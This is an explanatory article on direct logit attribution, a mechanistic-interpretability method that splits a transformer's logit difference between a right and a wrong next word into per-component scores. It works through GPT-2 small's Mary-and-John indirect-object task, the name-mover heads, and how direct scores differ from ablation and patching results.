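# Comparing a right and a wrong next word with direct logit attribution

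## How a model's preference for one word over another is split into parts

Direct logit attribution is a method for measuring how much each part of a language model favours a given next word. The model gives every possible next word a numerical score. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, that score is very nearly the sum of amounts added by hundreds or thousands of internal parts, and the method calculates those amounts. Researchers mostly apply it to the difference between the scores of a right word and a plausible wrong one, because a part that raises both scores equally doesn't affect which word scores higher. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow.

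The usual test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". English speakers finish it with "Mary". "John" is a plausible mistake because it fits the grammar and has already appeared twice. To answer correctly, a model has to detect which name is repeated and output the other. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, does this and is small enough for researchers to study piece by piece.

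### What the model adds up

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GPT-2's list has 50,257 entries, and the sentence about the shops has fourteen tokens, counting the comma. Each name is one token, including the space before it. The space can change how many tokens a name takes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. Comparing two next words is simplest when both are single tokens, because the model scores one token at a time.

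The model computes a logit for every token on the list, which is a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one.

The residual stream runs from the tokens to the logits. At each position in the text, it is a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). This vector starts as the embedding, which represents the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The final vector is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers have added. A later layer can cancel what an earlier layer added only by adding the opposite.

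Each layer does this with attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, so a head at the final "to" can copy information from the position of "Mary". GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers. Layer and head numbers start at zero, and L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9. The MLP layer processes each position separately. A "component" is anything that adds a vector to the stream: the embedding, a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron inside one.

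Each attention head can be treated as a separate component, even though software normally computes all the heads of a layer together. The software stacks the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, and showed that the product equals the sum of each head's result multiplied by its own block. The heads in a layer therefore act independently, and each adds its own output to the residual stream.

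The last step turns the stream into logits. Each token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector with as many entries as the stream. To get a token's logit, the model normalises the final stream at the last position and takes its dot product with that token's unembedding vector, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the products. The further the stream points in the direction of Mary's unembedding vector, the higher Mary's logit.

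### The formula

Normalisation is the only step that complicates the split. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned constant. RMSNorm, common in newer models, skips the mean subtraction and the added constant, and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Everything except the division is linear, so one can subtract the mean from each component's output separately, multiply the gain into the unembedding vectors in advance, and turn the added constant into a fixed bias on each token's logit. That leaves a division by a single number, S.

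Write x for the final stream, c₁ to cₙ for the vectors that the components wrote at the last position, u_t for the unembedding vector of token t (with the gain already in it) and b_t for that token's bias. Then

x = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

logit(t) = x · u_t / S + b_t

Subtracting John's logit from Mary's gives

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = x · (u_Mary − u_John) / S + (b_Mary − b_John)

A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products. The first term on the right therefore falls apart into one number per component, and that number is the component's score:

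score(c) = c · (u_correct − u_alternative) / S

A positive score means the component raises the correct token's logit relative to the alternative's, and a negative score means it lowers it. A score of zero means the component changes both logits by the same amount. All the scores plus the difference in bias between the two tokens add up to the model's logit difference.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, state the same identity for models with RMSNorm and use it to check their measurements. They gave Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, two open models with three to four billion parameters, a list of example sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", followed by a new sentence to label. They added up what the embedding and every head and MLP layer contributed to the gap between the two labels. On average, the totals differed from the models' own gap by 0.045 and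 0.048. These errors probably come from rounding, since they ran the models in a 16-bit number format; *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports an error of at most 0.0001 for a similar decomposition. A correct total checks only the arithmetic, because the identity holds for any model of this design. Gao and Gao note that it does not test whether their account of the parts is right.

S depends on all the components because it measures the size of their sum. The method uses the value of S from the actual run for every component, so the split describes that run exactly. A score only approximates what would happen without the component, because removing it would also change S. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* of TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, justifies using a fixed S on the ground that S reflects the whole stream, while usually only a few directions in the stream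 are relevant to any one component.

The bias terms can also contribute to the logit difference. In GPT-2 small, according to TransformerLens, the constant in the final LayerNorm alone puts John's logit about 1 above Mary's, whatever the sentence, roughly because John is the more common name. The TransformerLens demo runs each sentence twice, once with John giving the bag to Mary and once with Mary giving it to John, and averages the results. This removes the bias, because it helps the right answer in one version and hurts it by the same amount in the other.

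The split can go further than heads and layers. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons plus a constant, so each neuron can have a score. A head's output is a weighted sum over the earlier positions it copies from, so we can split its score by position to see how much came through "Mary" and how much through each "John". *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the split by position to compare how much two stretches of a prompt contribute to the next token.

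### Why researchers subtract one logit from the other

Training rewards a model for giving the right token a high log-probability, and a logit is a slightly different thing. By the definition of softmax,

log-probability(t) = logit(t) − Z

where Z is the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary. Z is the same for every token. If a model added 5 to all its logits, Z would rise by 5 as well and no probability would change, so a single logit has no fixed meaning by itself. In a difference between two tokens, Z cancels. The logit difference equals the difference in log-probability, and a difference of D means that the model gives the correct token e^D times the probability of the alternative.

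For a variant of the sentence in which the two visit a store and John then hands over some milk, TransformerLens prints a logit of 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John" in GPT-2 small. The difference is 2.74, so "Mary" should be e^2.74, or about 15.5, times as probable as "John". The printed probabilities are 70.07% and 4.54%, a ratio of 15.4, which agrees to within rounding.

The same printout shows a second reason for subtracting. The second-ranked token after "Mary" is "the", just above "John", with "them" and "his" close behind. Before choosing between the names, the model has to determine whether the next word should be a name, an article or a pronoun. Components that help determine this raise the logits of both names, and subtracting one logit from the other cancels that shared increase. Subtracting a different wrong token would cancel different contributions, so the result depends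 on which one is used.

Training improves the log-probability, but it can't be split among components the way a logit can, because its normalizing term, Z, is not a sum over components. Neel Nanda gives an extreme case in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*: a hundred components each add 1 to the right token's logit, and the next-highest logit is 0. The log-probability is then so close to its maximum that deleting any one component hardly changes it, although together they account for the right token's whole lead. Splitting the logit instead gives each component a score of 1.

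When a question has no natural wrong answer, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, subtract the average unembedding vector of the whole vocabulary from the right answer's vector. This also removes anything a component adds equally to every logit. For the sentence about Mary and John, they compare the two names instead, since subtracting one name's vector from the other's already cancels that constant.

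### An invented example

Suppose a model has a stream of only two numbers, with S = 1 and no biases. Let Mary's unembedding vector be (1, 0) and John's (0, 1), so the first number in the stream is Mary's logit and the second is John's. The direction u_Mary − u_John is (1, −1). Three components write to the stream at the final "to", and the embedding contributes nothing.

| Component | Writes | Adds to Mary's logit | Adds to John's logit | Score |
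|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Head B | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| MLP layer | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Final stream | (2.5, 1.7) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The logit difference is 0.8, and since e^0.8 is about 2.2, the model prefers Mary by odds of about 2.2 to 1. This preference comes from head A. Head B reduces it by lowering Mary's logit and raising John's a little. The MLP layer has a score of zero because it adds the same amount to both logits, although it would rank second, after head A, if we looked at Mary's logit alone.

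### The logit lens and the origin of the method

The logit lens is an older technique that is easy to confuse with direct logit attribution. It takes the whole stream after some layer, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding vectors as if the model ended there, and reads off the prediction. If head A in the example is in the first layer, and head B and the MLP layer are in the second, reading the accumulated stream after each of them in turn gives logit differences of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.8. The component scores are the changes between these readings: up 1.5, down 0.7 and no change. In a real model, the changes match the scores only if every reading uses the same S, as in TransformerLens' version. The ordinary logit lens recalculates the normalisation at each depth.

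The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using the larger versions of GPT-2. The early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. The guesses then improved gradually, often coming close to the final prediction well before the last layer. But in a sentence that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model settled on the second "plasma" only in its very last layers. According to the post, the lens works because each layer only adds to the stream, so training is unlikely to change the coordinates from one layer to the next. However, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposed a lens with a learned translation step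 instead.

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues moved from studying the accumulated stream to studying its parts. They regarded the stream as just a sum, and the heads and neurons that write to it as the proper objects of study, so they multiplied out the weights to see how each part connects to the logits. One of their diagrams shows the "logit effect" of a single head on the next token, which is direct logit attribution, although they did not call it that. They used toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and they set normalisation aside. Wang and colleagues' 2022 paper on the Mary-and-John task, *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied the approach to GPT-2 small. Authors still differ over whom to credit. Chen and colleagues cite the 2020 blog post for the method, while *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* cites the 2021 and 2022 papers.

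### Direct effect and total effect

The "direct" in the name is a limit on what the score covers. A component's vector reaches the logits by two routes. It stays in the stream until the end, where the unembedding vectors meet it, and on the way there later heads and MLP layers read it and write something different because of it. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, puts this in one line. If a is a head's output, W_U the matrix of all unembedding vectors and R(a) everything the model computes afterwards, then, leaving out normalisation,

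logits = W_U a + W_U R(a)

The first term is the direct part and the second the indirect part. Direct logit attribution computes the first.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define the matching effects in terms of interventions. They measure a direct effect by changing one component's output while holding all the others at their original values. They measure a total effect by changing the same output and letting everything after it recompute. They also link the direct effect to the score by proving that, with the final scale held fixed, setting a component's output to zero has a direct effect on a logit exactly as large as the component's contribution.

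In the invented example, the direct effect of removing head A is a loss of 1.5, which takes the difference from 0.8 to −0.7 and puts John ahead. But if head B only pushes back against whichever name head A has raised, it writes nothing once A is gone. The MLP layer still treats the names alike, so the difference ends at 0, and the total effect is a loss of 0.8. Both numbers are correct, but only the total effect includes head B's response to the removal. When McGrath and colleagues compared the two effects in a language model with 7 billion parameters, they found little correlation between them in most layers.

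Only what components write at the last position, the final "to", can directly affect the prediction of the next token. An attention head that detects at the second "John" that the name has occurred before may be essential to the answer, but its output there can reach the final position only through another attention head, so its direct effect is always zero.

The direct score can be misleading even for components that write at the last position. Gema and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, list what the direct path leaves out. The changing scale matters least, because at any one step it is about the same for all heads and does not alter their ranking. Later heads are a bigger problem because they can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote, and cancellation can even give the direct score the wrong sign. Later MLP layers are the biggest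 problem, because a head may write something that bears no resemblance to the answer until an MLP layer converts it, and no dot product with an unembedding vector will detect that contribution.

Measuring a component's total effect requires intervening in a running model. Ablation, one of two common ways to do this, replaces the component's output with something uninformative and records how the prediction changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on some other prompt. Nanda's glossary cautions that this choice can distort the result. If an output always lies between 100 and 102, later layers may rely on it as a constant, and replacing it with zero will then break the model on every task. The average can also be a value that never occurs, as when the outputs lie on a circle and their average is its centre.

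Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one relevant respect, such as "…John gave the bag to" and "…Mary gave the bag to" after the same opening. The researcher runs the model on the second prompt, where "John" is the right answer, but replaces one internal value with the value from the first. If the logit difference swings towards "Mary", that value carries information that determines which name the model favours. TransformerLens reports the swing as a fraction, where 0 means no change and 1 means that copying that one value fully restores the first prompt's logit difference.

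Gao and Gao used direct scores and patching on the same model, and the two methods attributed the result to different layers. In Qwen3-4B, with twelve labelled examples in the prompt, the right label scored 0.68 higher than the wrong one on average. By direct score, attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed 0.66 of that gap and attention in layers 21 to 29 only 0.14, while the late MLP layers reduced it by 0.11. For patching, they used pairs of shorter prompts. The second prompt in each pair had an example sentence of the opposite class, which shifted the gap by −1.80. Copying the outputs of twenty heads, from around layers 21 to 29, reproduced −1.08 of the shift, or 60%. The middle-to-late heads had computed the answer, and the last layers had mostly passed it on. Gao and Gao then repeated the copying while preventing the heads and MLP layers from layer 30 onwards from changing in response.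 This left little but the direct route, and the twenty heads' effect shrank to −0.39.

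## Mary and John at the shops: layers and heads in GPT-2 small

Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, wrote its exploratory notebook to show how far a quick analysis can get with the sentence about the shops. In a much slower analysis, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had already identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that together are mostly responsible for choosing the name. Nanda gave up some of that rigour for speed and began with direct logit attribution. A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task, and Nanda writes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that this method finds the end of one. The end is the easiest part to understand because we already know what a logit means.

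Researchers call the task indirect object identification, since the missing word is the indirect object of "gave".

### Eight prompts in four pairs

Nanda wrote four sentences with two names each and ran every sentence twice, changing only which name is repeated in the second clause. One pair is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the right next word is "Mary", and "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to", where it is "John". The other pairs have Tom and James at the park with a ball, Dan and Sid at the shops with an apple, and Martin and Amy at the park with a drink.

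Every name is a single token. If a name took two tokens, the logit difference would compare part of that name with the whole of the other, and every later word would shift by one position.

The prompts are also all 15 tokens long, counting a marker that opens the text. (OpenAI did not train GPT-2 with an opening marker, but Nanda finds that the model often behaves more steadily with one.) The lengths match mainly because the code stacks the eight prompts as rows of one table and reads the logits from the last column. If one row were shorter, padding would fill its last column, and the logits there would no longer be the prediction after "to". Nanda suggests evening out the lengths with filler words, or putting the padding on the left. Matching the prompts word for word also makes the repeated name the eleventh token in every prompt, so one can average anything measured at that position over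 all eight.

These are the logit differences that TransformerLens prints for the eight prompts, grouped by pair. The average is half the sum of the two results, and the lean is half the gap between them.

| Names, in the order of the first clause | First name is right | Second name is right | Average | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 3.20 | 3.34 | 3.27 | 0.07 to Mary |
| Tom and James | 2.71 | 3.80 | 3.25 | 0.54 to James |
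| Dan and Sid | 1.72 | 5.28 | 3.50 | 1.78 to Sid |
| Martin and Amy | 2.60 | 5.77 | 4.18 | 1.58 to Amy |

GPT-2 small gets all eight prompts right. The mean logit difference is 3.55, which Nanda rounds to 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. The difference varies widely between prompts. The odds are less than 6 to 1 for "Dan" over "Sid" (a difference of 1.72) and about 320 to 1 for "Amy" over "Martin" (5.77).

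Most of this spread comes from a bias towards particular names rather than from how well the model handles the task. Suppose the model gives the right name an advantage of s, whichever name that is, and gives one name in the pair an extra advantage of b whether or not it is right. The difference is then s + b when that name is right and s − b when it is wrong, so the average of the two is s. The averages for the four pairs range only from 3.25 to 4.18. Dan and Sid, the pair with the widest gap, average 3.50, almost the same as the overall mean.

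Pairing also removes the built-in lean of about 1 logit towards "John" that comes from the constant in the final LayerNorm. That lean doesn't show up in the first row of the table, where the two results are nearly equal and lean slightly towards "Mary". Something else in the model must therefore favour "Mary" by about 1 logit in this sentence, regardless of who hands over the bag. Less of the lean disappears in the sentence about the milk. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* gives 4.276 when "John" is right and 2.738 when "Mary" is right, so s is about 3.51 and a lean of 0.77 towards "John" remains. A researcher who ran only one version of either sentence couldn't tell s from b.

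In all four pairs, the model does better when the right name is the second one in the first clause, though for John and Mary the margin is tiny. The lean could be towards certain names or towards the more recent one. We can't tell which from these prompts, because Nanda never swaps "John and Mary" for "Mary and John". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists that swap as a separate variation from changing who gives and who receives. Both kinds of lean cancel in the average.

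The same cancelling applies to each component. A head that raises the logit of "John" by 1 whoever is giving the bag scores −1 in one version and +1 in the other, so its average is zero. Averaging leaves only the part of a component's output that depends on which name the sentence repeats, which is the part we want.

The mean from this small sample of eight prompts agrees with the mean from a much larger one. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured a mean difference of 3.56. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because words such as "the" and "them" also get some of the probability. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports a larger difference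 of 5.26 for a small recent model, EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct, or odds of about 190 to 1.

The task suits the method unusually well because it has one obvious wrong answer, every prompt has a natural counterpart, and templates can generate thousands more prompts. In his glossary, Nanda accepts the criticism that researchers picked the problem because it was easy to interpret, and he expects other tasks to be harder.

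### From the whole stream to single layers

In the notebook, Nanda first checks the method by applying the dot product to the whole final stream at "to". The average is 3.552, exactly the model's own figure. Nanda can leave the bias terms out of the sum because they cancel across the pairs.

Nanda then takes the same dot product at earlier points in the model, which gives 25 readings, one at the start and one after each of the twelve attention layers and twelve MLP layers. The change from one reading to the next is the score of the layer in between.

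The first reading has to be zero because the residual stream at the last position then holds only the embedding of "to" and its position, which are the same in both versions of a prompt. The readings show no ability to do the task until layer 7. Nearly all of the rise comes from the attention part of layer 9. The difference falls after that, so GPT-2 small would favour the right name more strongly if its output came straight after layer 9.

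This looks different from the gradual improvement that nostalgebraist saw with the logit lens in 2020, but the two results don't conflict. nostalgebraist looked at the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, which early layers can improve by making nouns or names more likely. The logit difference compares only two names, so it leaves out that improvement.

The early layers can still contribute even though the line is flat up to layer 7, because the readings cover only the last position. Up to that layer, the information about the repeated name is at the second "John", as Nanda's later patching experiments confirm.

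Scoring the layers one at a time shows the same result more clearly. Attention layer 9 raises the difference a lot, attention layers 10 and 11 lower it, and the MLP layers contribute very little. Nanda finds this unsurprising because the answer is already in the prompt and the model only has to move it to the end, which is what attention layers do.

The model needs its MLP layers for this task. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of MLP layers with averages. The model still did well when they replaced the output of any single MLP layer after the first, but it could no longer do the task when they replaced the outputs of all those layers at once. The near-zero scores show that MLP layers don't directly favor "Mary" over "John" at the last position. They may still prepare information that the heads use.

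### Four heads out of 144

An attention layer's score is the sum of its twelve heads' scores, plus a constant for the layer. Splitting all twelve layers this way gives 144 head scores, most of them close to zero. Two heads, L9H6 and L9H9, strongly favour the right name and account for the jump at layer 9. The fall afterwards comes from L10H7 and L11H10, which strongly favour the wrong name. Several other heads have smaller scores in either direction.

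L9H9 has the highest score, 2.99, which by itself would multiply the odds of the right name by about 20. This is 84% of the final difference of 3.55, but such percentages are misleading when some scores are negative. The other components add up to only 0.57 because large positive and negative scores among them mostly cancel. Nanda estimates that L10H7 favours the wrong name by a factor of seven, a score of about −1.9, so the remaining components, notably L9H6, must add up to about +2.5. The positive scores therefore total well over 100% of the final difference. L9H9's score also doesn't predict the effect of removing the head, since the difference falls by much less than 2.99 when Nanda deletes its output at the last position.

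Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, consistently favour the wrong name. This is surprising because training might be expected to remove parts that make the right answer less likely. The heads must have information about which answer is right, since a head that ignored the repeated name would average out to zero over the pairs. Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads, after the name mover heads that raise the right name. They speculated that the negative heads make the model less confident, which reduces the penalty in training when it is wrong. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a later finding that one of the model's heads pushes down whichever token is leading at that point.

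Wang and colleagues had found the same heads with a different method. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along paths to the logits that pass through no other attention head. The logit difference dropped sharply for L9H6, L9H9 and a third head, L10H0, and rose for L10H7 and L11H10. Unlike direct logit attribution, this method includes a head's effects through later MLP layers. MLP layers have little direct effect on this choice, so it is not too surprising that the two methods agree on the main heads.

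Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small with very similar sentences. They found the same four heads and the same pattern across layers, which starts at layer 7, peaks at layer 9 and has negative scores for layers 10 and 11. This confirms the calculation but adds little evidence about other sentences or models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses the grouping by Wang and colleagues as a reference answer, with L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 as name movers and L10H7 and L11H10 as their negative counterparts.

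### The two halves of a score

A component's score is one number made from two:

score(c) = c · u_Mary / S − c · u_John / S

The first half is what the component adds to Mary's logit, and the second is what it adds to John's. A positive score only means that the first is larger than the second. Here are four invented components with the same score of 2:

| What the component does | Adds to Mary's logit | Adds to John's logit | Score |
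|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "Mary" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowers "John" | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Raises both, "Mary" more | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Lowers both, "John" more | −1 | −3 | 2 |

These components suggest different explanations of how a model works. The first might copy the right answer from earlier in the sentence, and the second might suppress the wrong one. The third could be a head that responds to names in general, and the fourth could make some other word, such as "them", more likely. To find out which kind we have, we need to compute the component's contributions to the right word's logit and the wrong word's logit separately.

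TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* documents the object that stores a model's internal values. The object's attribution function takes a correct token and, optionally, an incorrect one. Given both, it returns what each component adds to the difference between their logits. Given only one, it returns what each component adds to that token's logit, so running it once for "Mary" and once for "John" gives the two parts of the difference separately.

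Unlike the difference, though, each half depends on what we count as zero. Suppose the second component in the table also adds 2 to every logit in the vocabulary. No probability changes, but its row becomes 2 and 0, the same as the first component's, so it now appears to raise Mary rather than lower John. The usual solution is to subtract the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from every token's vector. A half of +2 then means that the component raises the token's logit by 2 more than it raises the average logit. Nanda's notebook loads GPT-2 small with this adjustment already made.

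TransformerLens (2026) introduced a new way of loading models with version 3.0 in April, and by default it leaves the weights as their developers published them. The average then stays in the unembedding vectors, which can shift the separate results for the two names but not the difference between them. The gain of the final LayerNorm is also no longer multiplied into those vectors, so a dot product that leaves it out gets even the difference wrong. According to the TransformerLens documentation, calling enable_compatibility_mode() restores the old behaviour. The notebook's original code still runs.

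Even when we know a head's separate effects on "Mary" and "John", two tokens can be too few to show what it does. If a head raises "Mary" by 3 and "John" by 1, it may be raising every name by 1 and "Mary" by a further 2, which we could only tell by checking some unrelated names. The library's documentation describes choosing the tokens as "both important and difficult" and recommends also looking at a component's effect on all tokens.

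For the heads in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues did look at the two names separately. Over 500 samples, they took the dot product of each name mover head's output with each name's unembedding vector, and plotted it against the head's attention to that name. The more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They did not scale these dot products for the final LayerNorm, but report that approximate corrections gave similar plots. Because the name movers attend mostly to the right name, their positive scores come mainly from raising the logit of "Mary", with little effect on that of "John".

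The negative heads also attend to names, but they lower the logits of the names they attend to. L10H7 "favours John" in terms of the logit difference, making "John" seven times as likely relative to "Mary". But it does this mostly by lowering the logit of "Mary", so someone searching the model for a mechanism that promotes "John" would be looking for the wrong thing.

### Where the top heads look

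Before running any of this, Nanda worked through how a transformer might do the task. The hard part is detecting that "John" occurs twice. A head at the final "to" takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions, with weights that add up to one. If it gives a weight of 0.3 to each of two "John" tokens, the result looks the same as a weight of 0.6 on a single "John". Counting is therefore difficult from the end of the sentence, but much easier at the second "John", where a head only needs to check whether the current token has appeared before. Another head can then carry the result to "to".

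Nanda saw two natural ways the model could use this information to output "Mary". In the first, heads bring both names to the last position, and something then deletes the repeated one. An MLP layer would probably do this, since attention has difficulty cancelling a vector exactly. In the second, the information about the repeat stops certain heads from attending to "John", so they attend to "Mary" instead and copy her name to the output.

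Direct logit attribution can distinguish deleting "John" from copying "Mary". If an MLP layer deleted "John", it would have a large positive score, and splitting that score by name would reveal a drop in John's logit. If heads copied "Mary", attention heads would have the large scores, and the split would reveal a rise in Mary's logit. The scores clearly fit copying. Nanda admits having already read the published answer, so this was not much of a test, but the reasoning works equally well for someone who hasn't read it.

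Nanda next displays the attention patterns on the first prompt for the three heads with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. Only the row for the final "to" matters for a direct score. In that row, both the name movers and the negative name movers attend to "Mary", but they differ in what they write after reading from that position.

An attention pattern is weak evidence of what a head does, because it shows only which position the head reads from. By layer 9, the residual stream at that position may hold much more than the word itself. Nanda gives the example of a full stop, where the model might store a summary of the whole sentence. A head that attends to the full stop may be reading that summary rather than anything about punctuation. Similarly, a head that attends to "Mary" could pick up something other than the name.

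Wang and colleagues tested directly whether these heads copy names. They took the stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP layer, when it still holds little more than the name. They passed this through a head's weights as if the head attended only to that position, and converted the result into a ranking of all possible next tokens. For each of the three name mover heads, the original name ranked in the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative heads, they first reversed the sign of the output, and the name then ranked in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. So these heads copy names in general, not just in the sentence about the shops, though the two negative heads do so with the sign reversed.

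The scores can't explain why the heads attend to "Mary". A name mover would copy "John" just as readily if it attended to that name, but over the sentences that Wang and colleagues generated, the name movers gave the right name an average of 0.59 of their attention. Whatever directs their attention there adds little or nothing directly to either name's logit, so its own direct score can be close to zero.

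## A two-head model of the same task: what subtracting the wrong name hides

Wang and colleagues needed 26 heads to explain how GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John". Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers from scratch on only this kind of choice, and two attention heads in a single layer were enough to make it. One of those heads mostly raises both names' logits together, so subtracting one logit from the other hides most of its effect.

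Adhikari reduced the sentence to an opening marker, three names such as "John Mary John", and a closing marker. The model then has to output the name that appears once. With six names and two markers, the vocabulary has eight tokens, and the residual stream is a vector of eight numbers. The models have no MLP layers and no normalisation. Only 60 sequences are possible, and every training batch contained all of them. Perfect accuracy therefore shows that a model of this size can solve these sequences, but not that its solution would work for new names or longer sentences.

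A model with no attention layer gave each of the six names the same probability, about 17%. With one head, the model gave about 50% to each of the two names in the sequence, without favoring the right one. With two heads, each half as wide to keep the number of weights the same, it got every sequence right. The logit difference between the two names is about zero in both models that failed, so it doesn't show that the one-head model had learned to rule out the other four names.

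To see how the two heads share the work, Adhikari compared what each one writes at the last position with four directions: the right name's vector, the wrong name's vector, their sum and their difference. The first head attends to the first two names, and its output lies closest to the sum. The second head attends to the repeated name in third place and to the name that appears once, and its output lies closest to the difference. Adding the two gives

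(u_right + u_wrong) + (u_right − u_wrong) = 2 u_right

The wrong name cancels and the right name remains.

Adhikari warns that this division is only approximate, since the second head also writes partly along the right name's own direction and partly along the sum. The same architecture can also learn a different arrangement. When Adhikari trained it without any information about word order, both heads had similar attention patterns focused on the right name, and accuracy was about 70%.

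Nothing comes after these heads and there is no normalisation, so a head's direct score is also its total effect on the logit difference. If the first head's score is misleading, the cause is the subtraction, not later layers.

### The shared part and the contrast

Suppose a component adds a to the right token's logit and b to the wrong token's. We can rewrite any such pair as

shared part = (a + b) / 2

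contrast = (a − b) / 2

The right token gets the shared part plus the contrast, and the wrong token gets the shared part minus the contrast. The component's score, a − b, is therefore twice the contrast, and the shared part cancels. The four invented components with a score of 2 in the previous section all have a contrast of 1, but their shared parts are 1, −1, 2 and −2.

This invented model has a clean version of Adhikari's division. Head A adds 3 to the logits of both the right and the wrong name. Head B adds 3 to the right name's logit and subtracts 3 from the wrong name's. The logits of four other names stay at 0.

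| Heads in the model | Right name's logit | Wrong name's logit | Logit difference | Right name's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7% |
| A only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 45.5% |
| B only | 3 | −3 | 6 | 83.2% |
| Both | 6 | 0 | 6 | 98.8% |

Head A scores zero, and the logit difference is the same with or without it. But without head A, the model would give an unrelated name about one time in six.

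Whether this is a flaw depends on what we want to explain. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, argue that a head that boosts every name shouldn't count as part of the circuit for this task, so they see the logit difference's exclusion of it as an advantage. That is reasonable if we want to know why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but head A is half of the answer to why it predicts "Mary" at all. The simplest remedy is to report the shared part, again measured against the vocabulary's average, next to the score.

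A head that writes exactly the sum of the two vectors doesn't always score zero, either. Its score before scaling is

(u_right + u_wrong) · (u_right − u_wrong) = |u_right|² − |u_wrong|²

which is zero only if the two vectors have the same length. Otherwise the head slightly favours whichever name has the longer vector. Averaging over paired prompts removes this effect.

In a real model, the shared part can be so small that neither name is a likely answer. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the task through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. After 2,000 training steps, the version with 160 million parameters had a mean logit difference of −0.753 and preferred the right name on only 31.7% of prompts. On 98.67% of prompts, though, its top choice was neither name. "John" had an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%.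 By the end of training, the mean logit difference had risen to +3.790.

*Test, then Route* (2026) guards against this problem by counting a change of answer only if the two candidates have a combined probability of at least 0.30. The same check works for direct logit attribution and takes one line of code, run before computing any scores.

### Which wrong word to subtract

The idea of explaining a prediction by comparison is older than its use on attention heads. Yin and Neubig (2022) took it from the philosopher Peter Lipton and applied it to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. Their methods make the same subtraction but score the words of the prompt rather than the components of the model.

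Their main example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". The usual methods for explaining this prediction tend to point to the last word, "from". This is correct but not very informative, since "from" only explains why the next word is a verb ending in "-ing". The contrastive method's explanation depends on the alternative word. It points to "dog" to explain why the model predicts "barking" rather than "crying", and to "stop" to explain why it predicts "barking" rather than "walking", since people more often want to stop something unpleasant.

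Yin and Neubig also compared common words with 10,000 alternatives each and grouped the alternatives by which prompt words mattered. For "black", one group consisted mostly of other colours and another mostly of nationalities and places. In a user study, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary explanation and 65.6% with the contrastive version of the same method. The gain from the comparison was statistically significant but small.

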